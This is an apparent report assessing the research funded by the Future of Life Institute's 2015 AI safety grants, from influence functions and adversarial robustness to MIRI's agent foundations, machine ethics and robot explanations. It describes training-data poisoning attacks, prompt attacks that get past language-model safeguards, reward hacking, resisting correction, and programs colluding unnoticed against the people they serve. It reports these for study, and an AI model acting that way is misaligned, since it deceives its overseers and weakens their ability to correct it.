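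For a model with millions of parameters, H has trillions of entries, so Koh and Liang never wrote it out. They approximated H⁻¹∇L(test) once for each prediction, using products that are quick to compute, and then compared the result with each training example's gradient.

The theory assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. The researchers therefore compared its predictions with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for a simple model that recognised handwritten digits. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. The researchers kept this network to 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it repeatedly.

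In one test, Koh and Liang trained a model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 children who had not, which left 3 returning children out of 4, and the model then made many mistakes about other children. Looking at the model's parameters didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had more weight than being a child. Influence scores did reveal it, because the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

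The same mathematics can help an attacker. Koh and Liang used it to alter training images of dogs and fish in ways people could not see. They tried to make the model misclassify each of 591 test images, and succeeded for 57% of them by altering one of the 1,800 training images, and for all but one by altering ten. They retrained only the last layer of the network, and expected attacks to be harder with more training data.

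The paper thanks FLI and a Microsoft fellowship for support, so FLI deserves a good part of the credit. Others then applied the method to larger models. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) used it on models that process text. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used an approximation of H that took less computation to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that in larger models the most influential passages were more often related to an answer by theme than by shared wording. The method could help safety researchers find where a model learned an unwanted behaviour. But it estimates the effect of small changes, and a behaviour may come from thousands of documents together. Koh and Liang had already called the effect of groups of examples an open question.

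### Attacks and guarantees

By 2015 researchers knew that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Fuxin Li, also at Oregon State, used his grant to detect such adversarial examples. *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (Marquart 2017) reports that his team caught 90% of them, with false alarms on fewer than 10% of normal images. If attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Among 100,000 images of which 100 were adversarial, a detector at those limits would catch 90 and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. Li's images also came from attackers who were not trying to avoid the detector. Other researchers soon showed that strong attacks could defeat essentially all known detection methods.

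Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne wanted to help defenders by automating the attacks. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*, describes his plan for software that would probe any learning system for weaknesses. His group built a demonstration that altered one face until a recognition program mistook it for another. Rubinstein did not expect to remove the attacker's advantage, since a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defender.

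Usually, one researcher published a defence and another broke it. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to end this cycle by setting a mathematical limit on what any attack of a given size could do. This limit is easy to calculate for a simple linear classifier. Suppose an image has three pixels with weights of 2, −1 and 3, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The attacker can then shift the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3), or 0.6, so if the correct answer leads by 0.7, no attack of this size can change the classifier's answer.

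In a neural network, the weights that matter change from one image to the next. Some earlier defences had made the network insensitive to changes at the training images but very sensitive a tiny distance away, so stronger attacks succeeded. Raghunathan and colleagues needed to know the network's greatest sensitivity across all the images an attacker could produce. Calculating this exactly is impractical, so they solved an easier problem whose answer is always at least as large. They then trained the network to keep this upper limit small as well as to classify images correctly.

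On handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by up to a tenth of its range, the network had these error rates:

| Test | Error |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 4.2% |
| Strongest attack the researchers tried | About 16% |
| Any possible attack of this size | At most 35% |

The guarantee was real but weak, and it applied to a network with one hidden layer on one of the easiest tasks in the field. For networks trained in other ways, the calculated limit was usually too high to be useful. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), a second paper, gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had been trained without regard to its method. Another team, working at the same time, had certified a four-layer network with an error of at most 5.7%.

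Guarantees of this kind held up better than the alternatives. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reported that all nine uncertified defences from one major conference in 2018 had since failed. But it noted that certified defences protect only images close to the training data, and that attackers can avoid them with a different kind of change. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a poster and does not have to keep the change to each pixel within 0.1.

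### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The paper that did most to connect this research with worries about advanced AI was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in June 2016. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
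- Scalable oversight: its owner has too little time to check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Dietterich, Liang and Ziebart had proposed to study the last of these problems. Two of the paper's six authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, led FLI projects, and a third, Amodei, had advised Open Philanthropy on the first round of grants. The paper was otherwise not a product of the grants, since most of its authors worked at Google or OpenAI.

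Until then, much writing on AI safety had concerned hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei and colleagues described accidents that machine learning researchers could reproduce and study in existing systems. The encyclopedia article *AI safety* calls the paper one of the first and most influential technical agendas in the field. DeepMind's safety team published a similar agenda in 2018, with robustness as one of its three headings, and researchers organised a workshop around those headings the next year. FLI's grantees had been building the same audience, partly through a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning. The paper made the subject easier for a machine learning student to enter, but it is hard to say whether it changed what people studied or named a change already under way.

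### The same failures in language models

By 2026 the systems that mattered most were language models, and people attacked them mainly by writing prompts. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, use other models to screen questions and answers, and hire people to look for weaknesses before release. These measures have made misuse harder, but determined attackers still find prompts that get past them. Nobody has a guarantee for language models comparable to the one for systems that recognize handwritten digits. It isn't even clear how to define one, because there is no simple way to measure how much an attacker has changed a sentence.

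Calibration has a mixed record. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before the company trained it on human feedback, and much less so afterwards. Models that invent details when asked about an obscure person have the fault that Ziebart described in 2015.

Unfamiliar inputs have become harder to define. Dietterich could test whether a classifier detected them by showing it a class of object missing from its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has seen something related to almost any question, so developers can't draw a clear line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), a progress report on the problems in his earlier address, covers newer anomaly detectors built on deep networks and the detection of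 near misses. It focuses mainly on safety-critical applications, where it still makes sense to list the expected objects or events.

### Ordinary research under a safety label?

Critics could fairly say that this was ordinary machine learning. Banks, carmakers and armies want reliable classifiers, and DARPA, Microsoft and Huawei funded some of the same researchers. FLI had said it wanted to complement conventional funding, and this research fits that aim worse than any of the round's other technical work. An anomaly detector would also do little against the danger that worried many safety researchers most, a capable system that understands its situation well but pursues the wrong goal.

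Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) includes Liang's reply and explains the much larger grant he received two years after FLI's. Liang thought researchers could make measurable progress on robustness and uncertainty. He also thought the resulting principles were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most promising but funded him anyway. It also wanted to train young researchers, and the grant supported about three graduate students.

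The reply is persuasive for some of the work. A system that behaves well in training and badly once it has real power is a case of distributional shift, and influence functions might help explain that behaviour. The reply is much less persuasive for the work on tiny changes to pixels. Many researchers studied these for years and learned more about how brittle neural networks are than about how to fix them. Adversarial attacks were also a named topic of the larger grant, which began in July 2017, so the subject of Liang's later papers doesn't show which funder paid for them.

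Most of this line of research is rated *absorbed*. Anomaly detection, calibration and certified robustness are established academic subjects, and most people who work on them don't think of themselves as safety researchers. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses before release is *in use* at every leading AI company, but computer security experts had tested software this way for decades, and nothing connects the companies' practice to Rubinstein's grant. FLI has the strongest claim to credit for influence functions, which came directly out of a $255,160 award and still give researchers one of the few ways to investigate where a model's behaviour came from.

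## The mathematics of ideal agents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to know how a machine far more capable than people should reason, and paid little attention to the learning systems of 2015. They thought mathematicians should work this out before anyone could build such a machine. In their grant proposal, they compared the task to rocketry. In 1903, long before space flight, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions. The equation was a step towards understanding real rockets, although none of them fly under those conditions.

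MIRI, which also hosted the forecasting project AI Impacts, received $250,000 for this work, according to Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*. Fallenstein, who led the project, thought that superintelligent machines might be decades away and that researchers should use the time, as Marquart (2017) reports in *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*. The proposal covered four problems:

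- Corrigibility: how to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction.
- Embedded agents: AI theory usually treats an agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and its actions can change its own hardware and software.
- Cooperation: how several agents could work together flexibly.
- Ontology identification: how to find a goal again when the machine's picture of the world changes. A goal about "water", for example, has to survive the machine's discovery of molecules.

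### Why a machine can't simply trust its successor

Suppose a machine, the parent, designs an improved version of itself, the child. Both act only after proving that the action is safe. The parent can't check the child's future actions one by one, because the child is more capable and will face situations that the parent can't foresee. The parent needs a general argument: the child acts only on proofs, and whatever it proves is true, so whatever it does is safe.

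A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the middle step. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, states it with the symbol □S, which means "S has a proof in this system":

if the system proves □S → S, then the system proves S

In words, a system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself, "if L has a proof, then S is true", and assumes that the system proves □S → S:

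1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof.
2. Combining L with the fact that L has a proof gives S, so S has a proof too.
3. By the assumption, S is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, S is true. But that is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, S follows.

If the parent and child use the same proof system, the parent can approve only actions it could have proved safe without the child. If the parent accepted that everything the child proves is true, it would have to accept that if the child proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the parent could then prove that 0 = 1.

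The parent could trust a child that uses a weaker proof system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then use a weaker proof system than the one before, which makes this a poor way for agents to improve themselves.

Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, received $36,750 to implement partial solutions that existed only on paper. Creighton (2019) describes his attempt in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He chose an approach called model polymorphism, in which the parent proves that an action is safe for some number of further steps without specifying the number. This is meant to keep trust from running out after a fixed number of generations. Kumar tried to prove a theorem about this approach for agents in a toy world called Botworld, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step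 of a proof.

The theorem turned out to be a massive undertaking. Kumar's team built much of the software it would need and learned what a prototype agent would require, but did not build one. By 2019 Kumar was working on safety at DeepMind and still thought the problem was unavoidable. In Creighton's *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (2019), he considered allowing only limited upgrades, such as more memory, but concluded that telling safe upgrades from unsafe ones would take almost as much understanding as solving the whole problem.

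### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will.

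Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes S true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. Fallenstein, Christiano and four others proved this result and also showed that no opponent can cheat FairBot, provided the proof system proves only true statements about what the programs do.

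This FairBot may search for proofs forever. In 2016, Andrew Critch of MIRI published a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length, and the Future of Life Institute lists his paper among the results of its 2015 grant round. One of Levine's open problems is how long the proofs must be for two such programs to cooperate. Levine also warns that programs that understand each other this well could collude against the people they work for, who might not notice.

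### Betting on mathematics

A machine with limited time must often act before it has a proof. It then needs something like a probability for a mathematical statement that is already true or false. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

MIRI's answer in 2016, logical induction, treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day a slow process proves more theorems, and the prices change. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader (by the standard definition, one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

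For example, suppose the market sells shares in statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7" for 5 cents each, long before anyone has calculated the digits. If about one such digit in ten is a 7, a trader who buys every share gains 95 cents one time in ten and loses 5 cents the other nine times, for an average profit of 5 cents per share. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way forever, so its prices must eventually settle near 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalizes this argument to show that if an efficient program can find a pattern in mathematics, some trader can profit from it until the prices reflect it.

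Logical inductors also learn to trust their own future beliefs. This requires only a high probability that each belief will be correct, not a proof that all of them will be, which is why Kumar thought logical inductors might offer a way around the Löb problem.

However, the guarantee applies only in the long run. A lemma in *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are altered on a finite number of days, so its prices could be absurd for the first million days. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The theory gives a convincing definition of good reasoning under limited time, but engineers can't do much with it yet.

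### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, proposed a simpler idea in a 2016 paper that FLI lists among its results. A machine that always picks the highest-scoring plan may pick one that exploits a flaw in the score. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base policy that people consider reasonably safe, such as imitating a human worker. It ranks by score the plans that the base policy might choose, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

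If the base policy chooses a plan with probability p, the quantilizer chooses it with probability of at most p/q. Adding up the harm from every plan, weighted by its probability, gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base policy, whatever is wrong with the score. Suppose the base policy chooses equally among 1,000 plans, one of which would cause $1 million of damage and also happens to score highest:

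| System | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | $1,000,000 |

The bound is only useful if the base policy is already very safe, and a smaller q gives better plans but a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also weakens quickly over several choices. If a system quantilizes separately at each of three steps, with a tenfold limit at each, a harmful sequence could become up to 1,000 times as likely. Generating ten answers from a language model and keeping the best, a common way to improve its output, has the same tenfold limit. This follows from arithmetic and isn't evidence that developers took the idea from Taylor.

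FLI also lists *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau. If an owner keeps stopping a robot when it works outdoors in the rain, the robot earns less reward there and may learn to stay inside. Armstrong and Orseau defined what it means for interruptions not to distort learning in this way, and proved that some standard algorithms already meet the definition while others need only a small change. The off-switch game instead gives a robot a reason to accept being stopped. Marcus Hutter's 2018 grant funded work in the same mathematical tradition, on controlling an idealised AI. Hutter is best known for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and could never run on a real computer.

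### Growing a machine instead

Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA used his $196,650 grant to develop an alternative to proofs of safety. He objected that proofs describe an idealised world, that they are limited by Löb's theorem, and that someone still has to find a change worth proving safe (Revathi Kumar, *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, 2016). *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), the project's main paper, treats finding such changes as more important than proving them safe.

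Steunebrink's alternative was "experience-based AI". A machine starts from a small amount of code, the seed, and makes many tiny, reversible additions to itself without first reasoning about whether they are safe. It gradually adopts those that experience supports and drops the rest. Meanwhile, people teach it, test what it has understood, and decide whether to continue, repeat the lesson or redesign the machine. He compared this to childhood, when mistakes still do little harm.

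This avoids the logical paradoxes, but good behaviour by a weak machine is limited evidence of how a strong one would behave. Steunebrink and his colleagues thought the machine's values had to become constraints that it would protect as it grew. In October 2016 they had still not published their requirements for teaching values this way. Steunebrink spoke about the approach again in January 2017, in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017). By then he also worked at NNAISENSE, a company he had co-founded. The grant record lists four papers, one from 2013, but not the widely applicable method he had promised.

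His general expectation has held up better than his project. Language-model agents now improve themselves by practising, storing memories and revising their own prompts, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys many such methods. These methods have no connection to the grant, and developers mostly keep a change because it works in tests, not because anyone has proved it safe.

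The remaining project in this group, led by Seth Herd, used a simplified model of the brain's motivational system to study whether a machine's goals would drift as it learned. FLI's selection of publications includes nothing by Herd.

### Five papers under review

Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research before it gave the institute any money. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Jacob Steinhardt, later an FLI grantee, disputed that AI researchers widely recognised reflection (a system's reasoning about itself) as an important problem. When MIRI became a candidate for a large grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute. The 18-month limit also excluded older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers,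 might have worked on.

| Result | Subject | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar | Reasoning about one's own proof system | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors*, a draft by Vadim Kosoy | Probabilities for mathematical statements | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues | Probabilities for mathematical statements | Sound but unimpressive |
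| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant and colleagues | Probabilities for mathematical statements | Sound but unimpressive |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | Probabilities for mathematical statements | No outside review |

Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed logical induction after a presentation, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a full day.

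They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted, more tentatively, that the agenda would reduce the risks from AI much. Most advisers did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic.

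Open Philanthropy therefore decided not to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, for several reasons. Few people were qualified to judge the research, so the reviewers might be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to step in if they were. MIRI had written about the problem of giving machines the right goals since at least 2001, when almost nobody else did. It attracted researchers to the field, offered useful disagreement with mainstream approaches and had just begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. But Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had put some AI researchers off the subject, and its staff had too little machine learning experience.

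MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress. In its reply, MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticism as reasonable, but pointed out that the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues had led directly to logical induction. This is a fair point, because the reviewers judged the two papers before that result was available to anyone outside MIRI.

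A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the level it had rejected in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in safety. Open Philanthropy had also made other AI grants by then, so a large one no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. It remained sceptical on balance, but now thought there was a more solid case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiasm is only weak evidence that research is good, but it was enough for a funder willing to accept long odds, because it is better evidence against the view that no outstanding researcher could see anything in the work.

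### Two programmes, two endings

In 2017 MIRI also began a separate programme, whose failure people often confuse with that of agent foundations. MIRI was trying to build AI on a basis other than gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and kept most of the work secret. The programme became MIRI's largest focus, and by 2020 the institute was spending just over $7.4 million a year, more than four times as much as in 2015.

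Nate Soares, MIRI's director, wrote in its 2020 update that this programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was the theory, the difficulty of the problem or how MIRI had worked on it. Outsiders can't tell either, because so little of the work is public.

Theoretical work continued on a smaller scale. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses is exactly right. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published their revised version of the draft that had received mixed reviews in 2016.

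MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided to part ways. MIRI had turned to persuading governments and the public that frontier AI development should stop. A reader of MIRI's newsletter objected that a pause is valuable because of the research people do during it, so an organisation that wants a pause should keep the researchers who would do that work.

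### What is left in 2026

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), Abram Demski, one of those who lost their jobs, asked readers to support him directly. He planned to continue studying when an agent that can modify itself will keep the properties that matter for its safety, which he saw mainly as a question of when one intelligence can trust another. He also wanted to work more openly, because secrecy had left MIRI's researchers without feedback and, in his view, slowed them down.

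The field is still small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference in Pittsburgh in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 places and logical induction among the topics. Related theory now has other funders too. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) gave $500,000 to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the decision and game theory of cooperation between machines. The laboratory's leader, Vincent Conitzer, had received an FLI grant in 2015 for work on machine ethics.

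Researchers also continue to use the results. According to Levine, a team has used the Lean language to check the theory of cooperation by proof, and has built software that automatically writes the proofs for pairs of programs. This task is simpler than Kumar's, but it suggests that AI could now do much of the work that was too laborious for him. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to a problem for which Jan Leike and colleagues published a solution in FLI's first round. An agent that learns by comparing hypotheses about the world needs one of them to be correct. If the world contains other agents like itself, the correct hypothesis has to describe agents that are reasoning about the first agent.

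Löb's theorem has reappeared in work on self-improving AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a limit on what a system can certify about its successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) presents its results on verifying self-modifications alongside MIRI's. Both papers use the theory to explain what a machine can't prove, but neither turns it into a method for making a machine safe.

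### Did the bet fail?

The programme arguably failed, because MIRI wanted the theory to be ready before capable AI arrived, and it wasn't. The 2016 reviewers said the work would probably not help if deep learning succeeded within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies all the leading systems. No major developer is known to use a logical inductor or a proof-based test of successors, and the people who started the programme have given up on it.

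Its defenders can answer that nobody tested it properly. The team was small, and for several years MIRI put most of its effort into the other programme. Soares and Yudkowsky ended the work because they expected to run out of time, not because they had found the theory wrong. In his slides for *Superintelligence Alignment*, Critch estimated that agent foundations might take 15 years to have an effect, which would mean the early 2030s. The theory was also meant for machines that redesign themselves, which are a much more practical concern now than in 2015.

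The mathematics may still prove useful, as its defenders say. But MIRI's plan had a deadline, and a plan that needs 15 years fails if the technology arrives in ten. The lack of a proper test also counts somewhat against the plan, because in more than a decade its supporters never found an intermediate result that engineers could try out.

Agent foundations has therefore *ended* as an organised programme, although a few dozen people continue the research. Game theory has *absorbed* the work on cooperation between programs, and experience-based AI has *ended*. FLI can claim a modest share of the credit for logical induction, quantilizers and Critch's theorem, all of which appear in its records. Its $250,000 was less than a sixth of MIRI's income for 2015 alone, so MIRI would probably have done most of this work anyway. FLI gets no credit for the paper that most impressed the 2016 reviewers,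 because Fallenstein and Kumar presented it in August 2015, a week before the grants began.

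## Building ethics and explanations into machines

The agents that MIRI studied would pursue whatever goal they had, good or bad. Researchers in machine ethics wanted to give a machine moral rules or moral judgment as well, so that it could recognise that an action was wrong even if it served the goal. Learning goals from people's behaviour isn't enough for this, because people often do things they think are wrong.

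In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $800,000 to four ethics projects and another $200,000 to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted robots to explain what they had done. Most of these researchers had near-term problems in mind. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who led one of the ethics projects, did not expect rogue AI to be a realistic threat for a long time, according to an FLI profile. He wanted machines to cope with the hard moral choices people face every day.

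### Rules for machines and rules for researchers

Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padua, received the largest of these grants, $275,000. She studied groups of people and machines that make decisions together, and planned to write ethical principles as constraints on those decisions. For example, before a group voted on a hospital's staff rota, a constraint could rule out any rota that left a ward without a nurse, however popular it was. Some constraints would be basic laws, and others would have priorities that depended on the situation. Because a machine can't be certain what its actions will cause, she also proposed a limit on the risk of breaking a law.

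Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted to give planning programs social norms that they would never knowingly violate. These programs search through possible sequences of actions for one that achieves a goal, but they can't tell a harmful side effect from a harmless one. The Future of Life Institute lists several papers by Rossi and her collaborators among the results of the round, but Weld's only listed result is a commentary published on a technology news site.

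At Oxford, Michael Wooldridge, Peter Millican and Paula Boddington worked on a code of ethics for AI researchers. Medical researchers have to consider ethical questions whenever they plan a study, and the Oxford team hoped to bring that habit to AI in medicine, autonomous vehicles and automated trading. They held a day of discussions in June 2016, and Boddington published *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* in 2017.

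### Learning from labelled cases

Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, with colleagues, set out their plan in a short 2017 paper, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that most AI programs evaluate an action only by its consequences, while people also care about promises, intentions and what others have done for them.

The trust game illustrates the difference. The first player has $100 and gives up $50. The experimenter triples this to $150 and hands it to the second player, who may return any amount. If he returns $75, the first player ends up with $125. A second player who cared only about money would return nothing, so a first player who expected this would give nothing. People usually do share, probably in part because keeping everything would betray someone who had trusted them.

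A programmer can't capture this just by making the second player generous, because what he owes depends on what the first player did. The team had earlier worked out what selfish players would do, changed the second player's preferences so that he wants the first to get back at least what she gave, and then solved the game again. This worked only for games with two players who can both see everything that has happened so far, as in chess. Game theory also leaves out some moral distinctions. It represents diverting a runaway train from one person to another the same way as letting it run, though many people think that only diverting it is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues suggested marking one option in each decision as "passive".

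Their other proposal was to learn moral judgment from examples:

1. Researchers describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, such as harm, fairness and loyalty.
2. People label the possible actions as right or wrong.
3. A program learns to predict these labels and applies what it has learned to new dilemmas.

People will disagree about some cases, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to protect a relative. The program could model each person's views and combine the models by vote. If two out of three models rated the lie acceptable, the program would allow it. Or the program could use only the values that everyone shares.

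Conitzer and colleagues argued that such a system might judge better than any one person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only if they differ from person to person, and a vote would turn a prejudice that most of the voters share into policy. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, so a program trained on them may learn the effects of the wording along with people's moral views.

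### Who should get the kidney?

The team tested the approach on kidney exchanges. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney that the patient's body would reject. Two such patient-donor pairs can sometimes swap donors, and longer cycles are possible. Several countries already used algorithms to find these matches, but committees had often set the priorities ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) looked for a more principled way to set them.

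The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about a patient a policy should and should not consider. Age was the most popular factor to consider, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) were next. The researchers gave each of these three factors two possible values, which produced eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose who should get the kidney in each, making 8,092 choices in total.

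The researchers converted the choices into a score for each patient:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
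| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The estimated probability that someone prefers one patient to another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. For the top two patients, this is 1 / 1.236, or 81%. Christiano's team used the same 1952 formula, written with exponentials, to train a robot to do backflips. Both groups were collecting comparisons at about the same time, but the formula was a standard tool, so neither had to learn it from the other.

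Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the matching with the highest total score among those that achieve it. They limited the scores to this role because a score of 1 against 0.236 doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important, and they hadn't asked anyone to weigh two patients against three.

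They compared the new algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations of a five-year period. Both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient about equally, while the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

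The size of the scores made little difference either. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, the matches were nearly the same. The order is therefore crucial, and it can depend on the statistical model. The paper also reports a second set of scores, not used in the simulations, calculated from the separate effects of age, drinking and health. These put the young heavy drinker (0.291) above the young light drinker with cancer in remission (0.132), although people's choices favoured the light drinker.

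Freedman and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Participants spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, or about 15 seconds per choice, and had no medical advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers wanted patients, donors and surgeons to help set any real priorities. Giving each patient a single score also hides disagreement among participants. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addressed that problem using the Duke team's data.

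### A robot that recounts its route

Veloso's group had mobile robots called CoBots that escorted visitors and carried things around the university's buildings. People who met one could not tell where it had been or why. In slides about the project, Veloso (2017) listed questions they might want to ask it, including "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?"

The group's answer was "verbalization", which Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso introduced in *Verbalization* (2016). A CoBot plans its route as a list of points on a map, where the researchers had labelled the offices, corridors, kitchens and lifts. The program labels the points on the route, merges neighbouring points with the same label, and describes each stretch using a sentence template. For a trip from office 3201 to office 7416, the robot reported that it had gone through the 3200 corridor and taken the lift to the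 seventh floor. It then listed the bridge, the kitchen and the 7400 corridor before its destination.

Users could choose how technical the account was, how much detail it gave and which part of the route it covered. Someone interested only in the last part of the same trip could get "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

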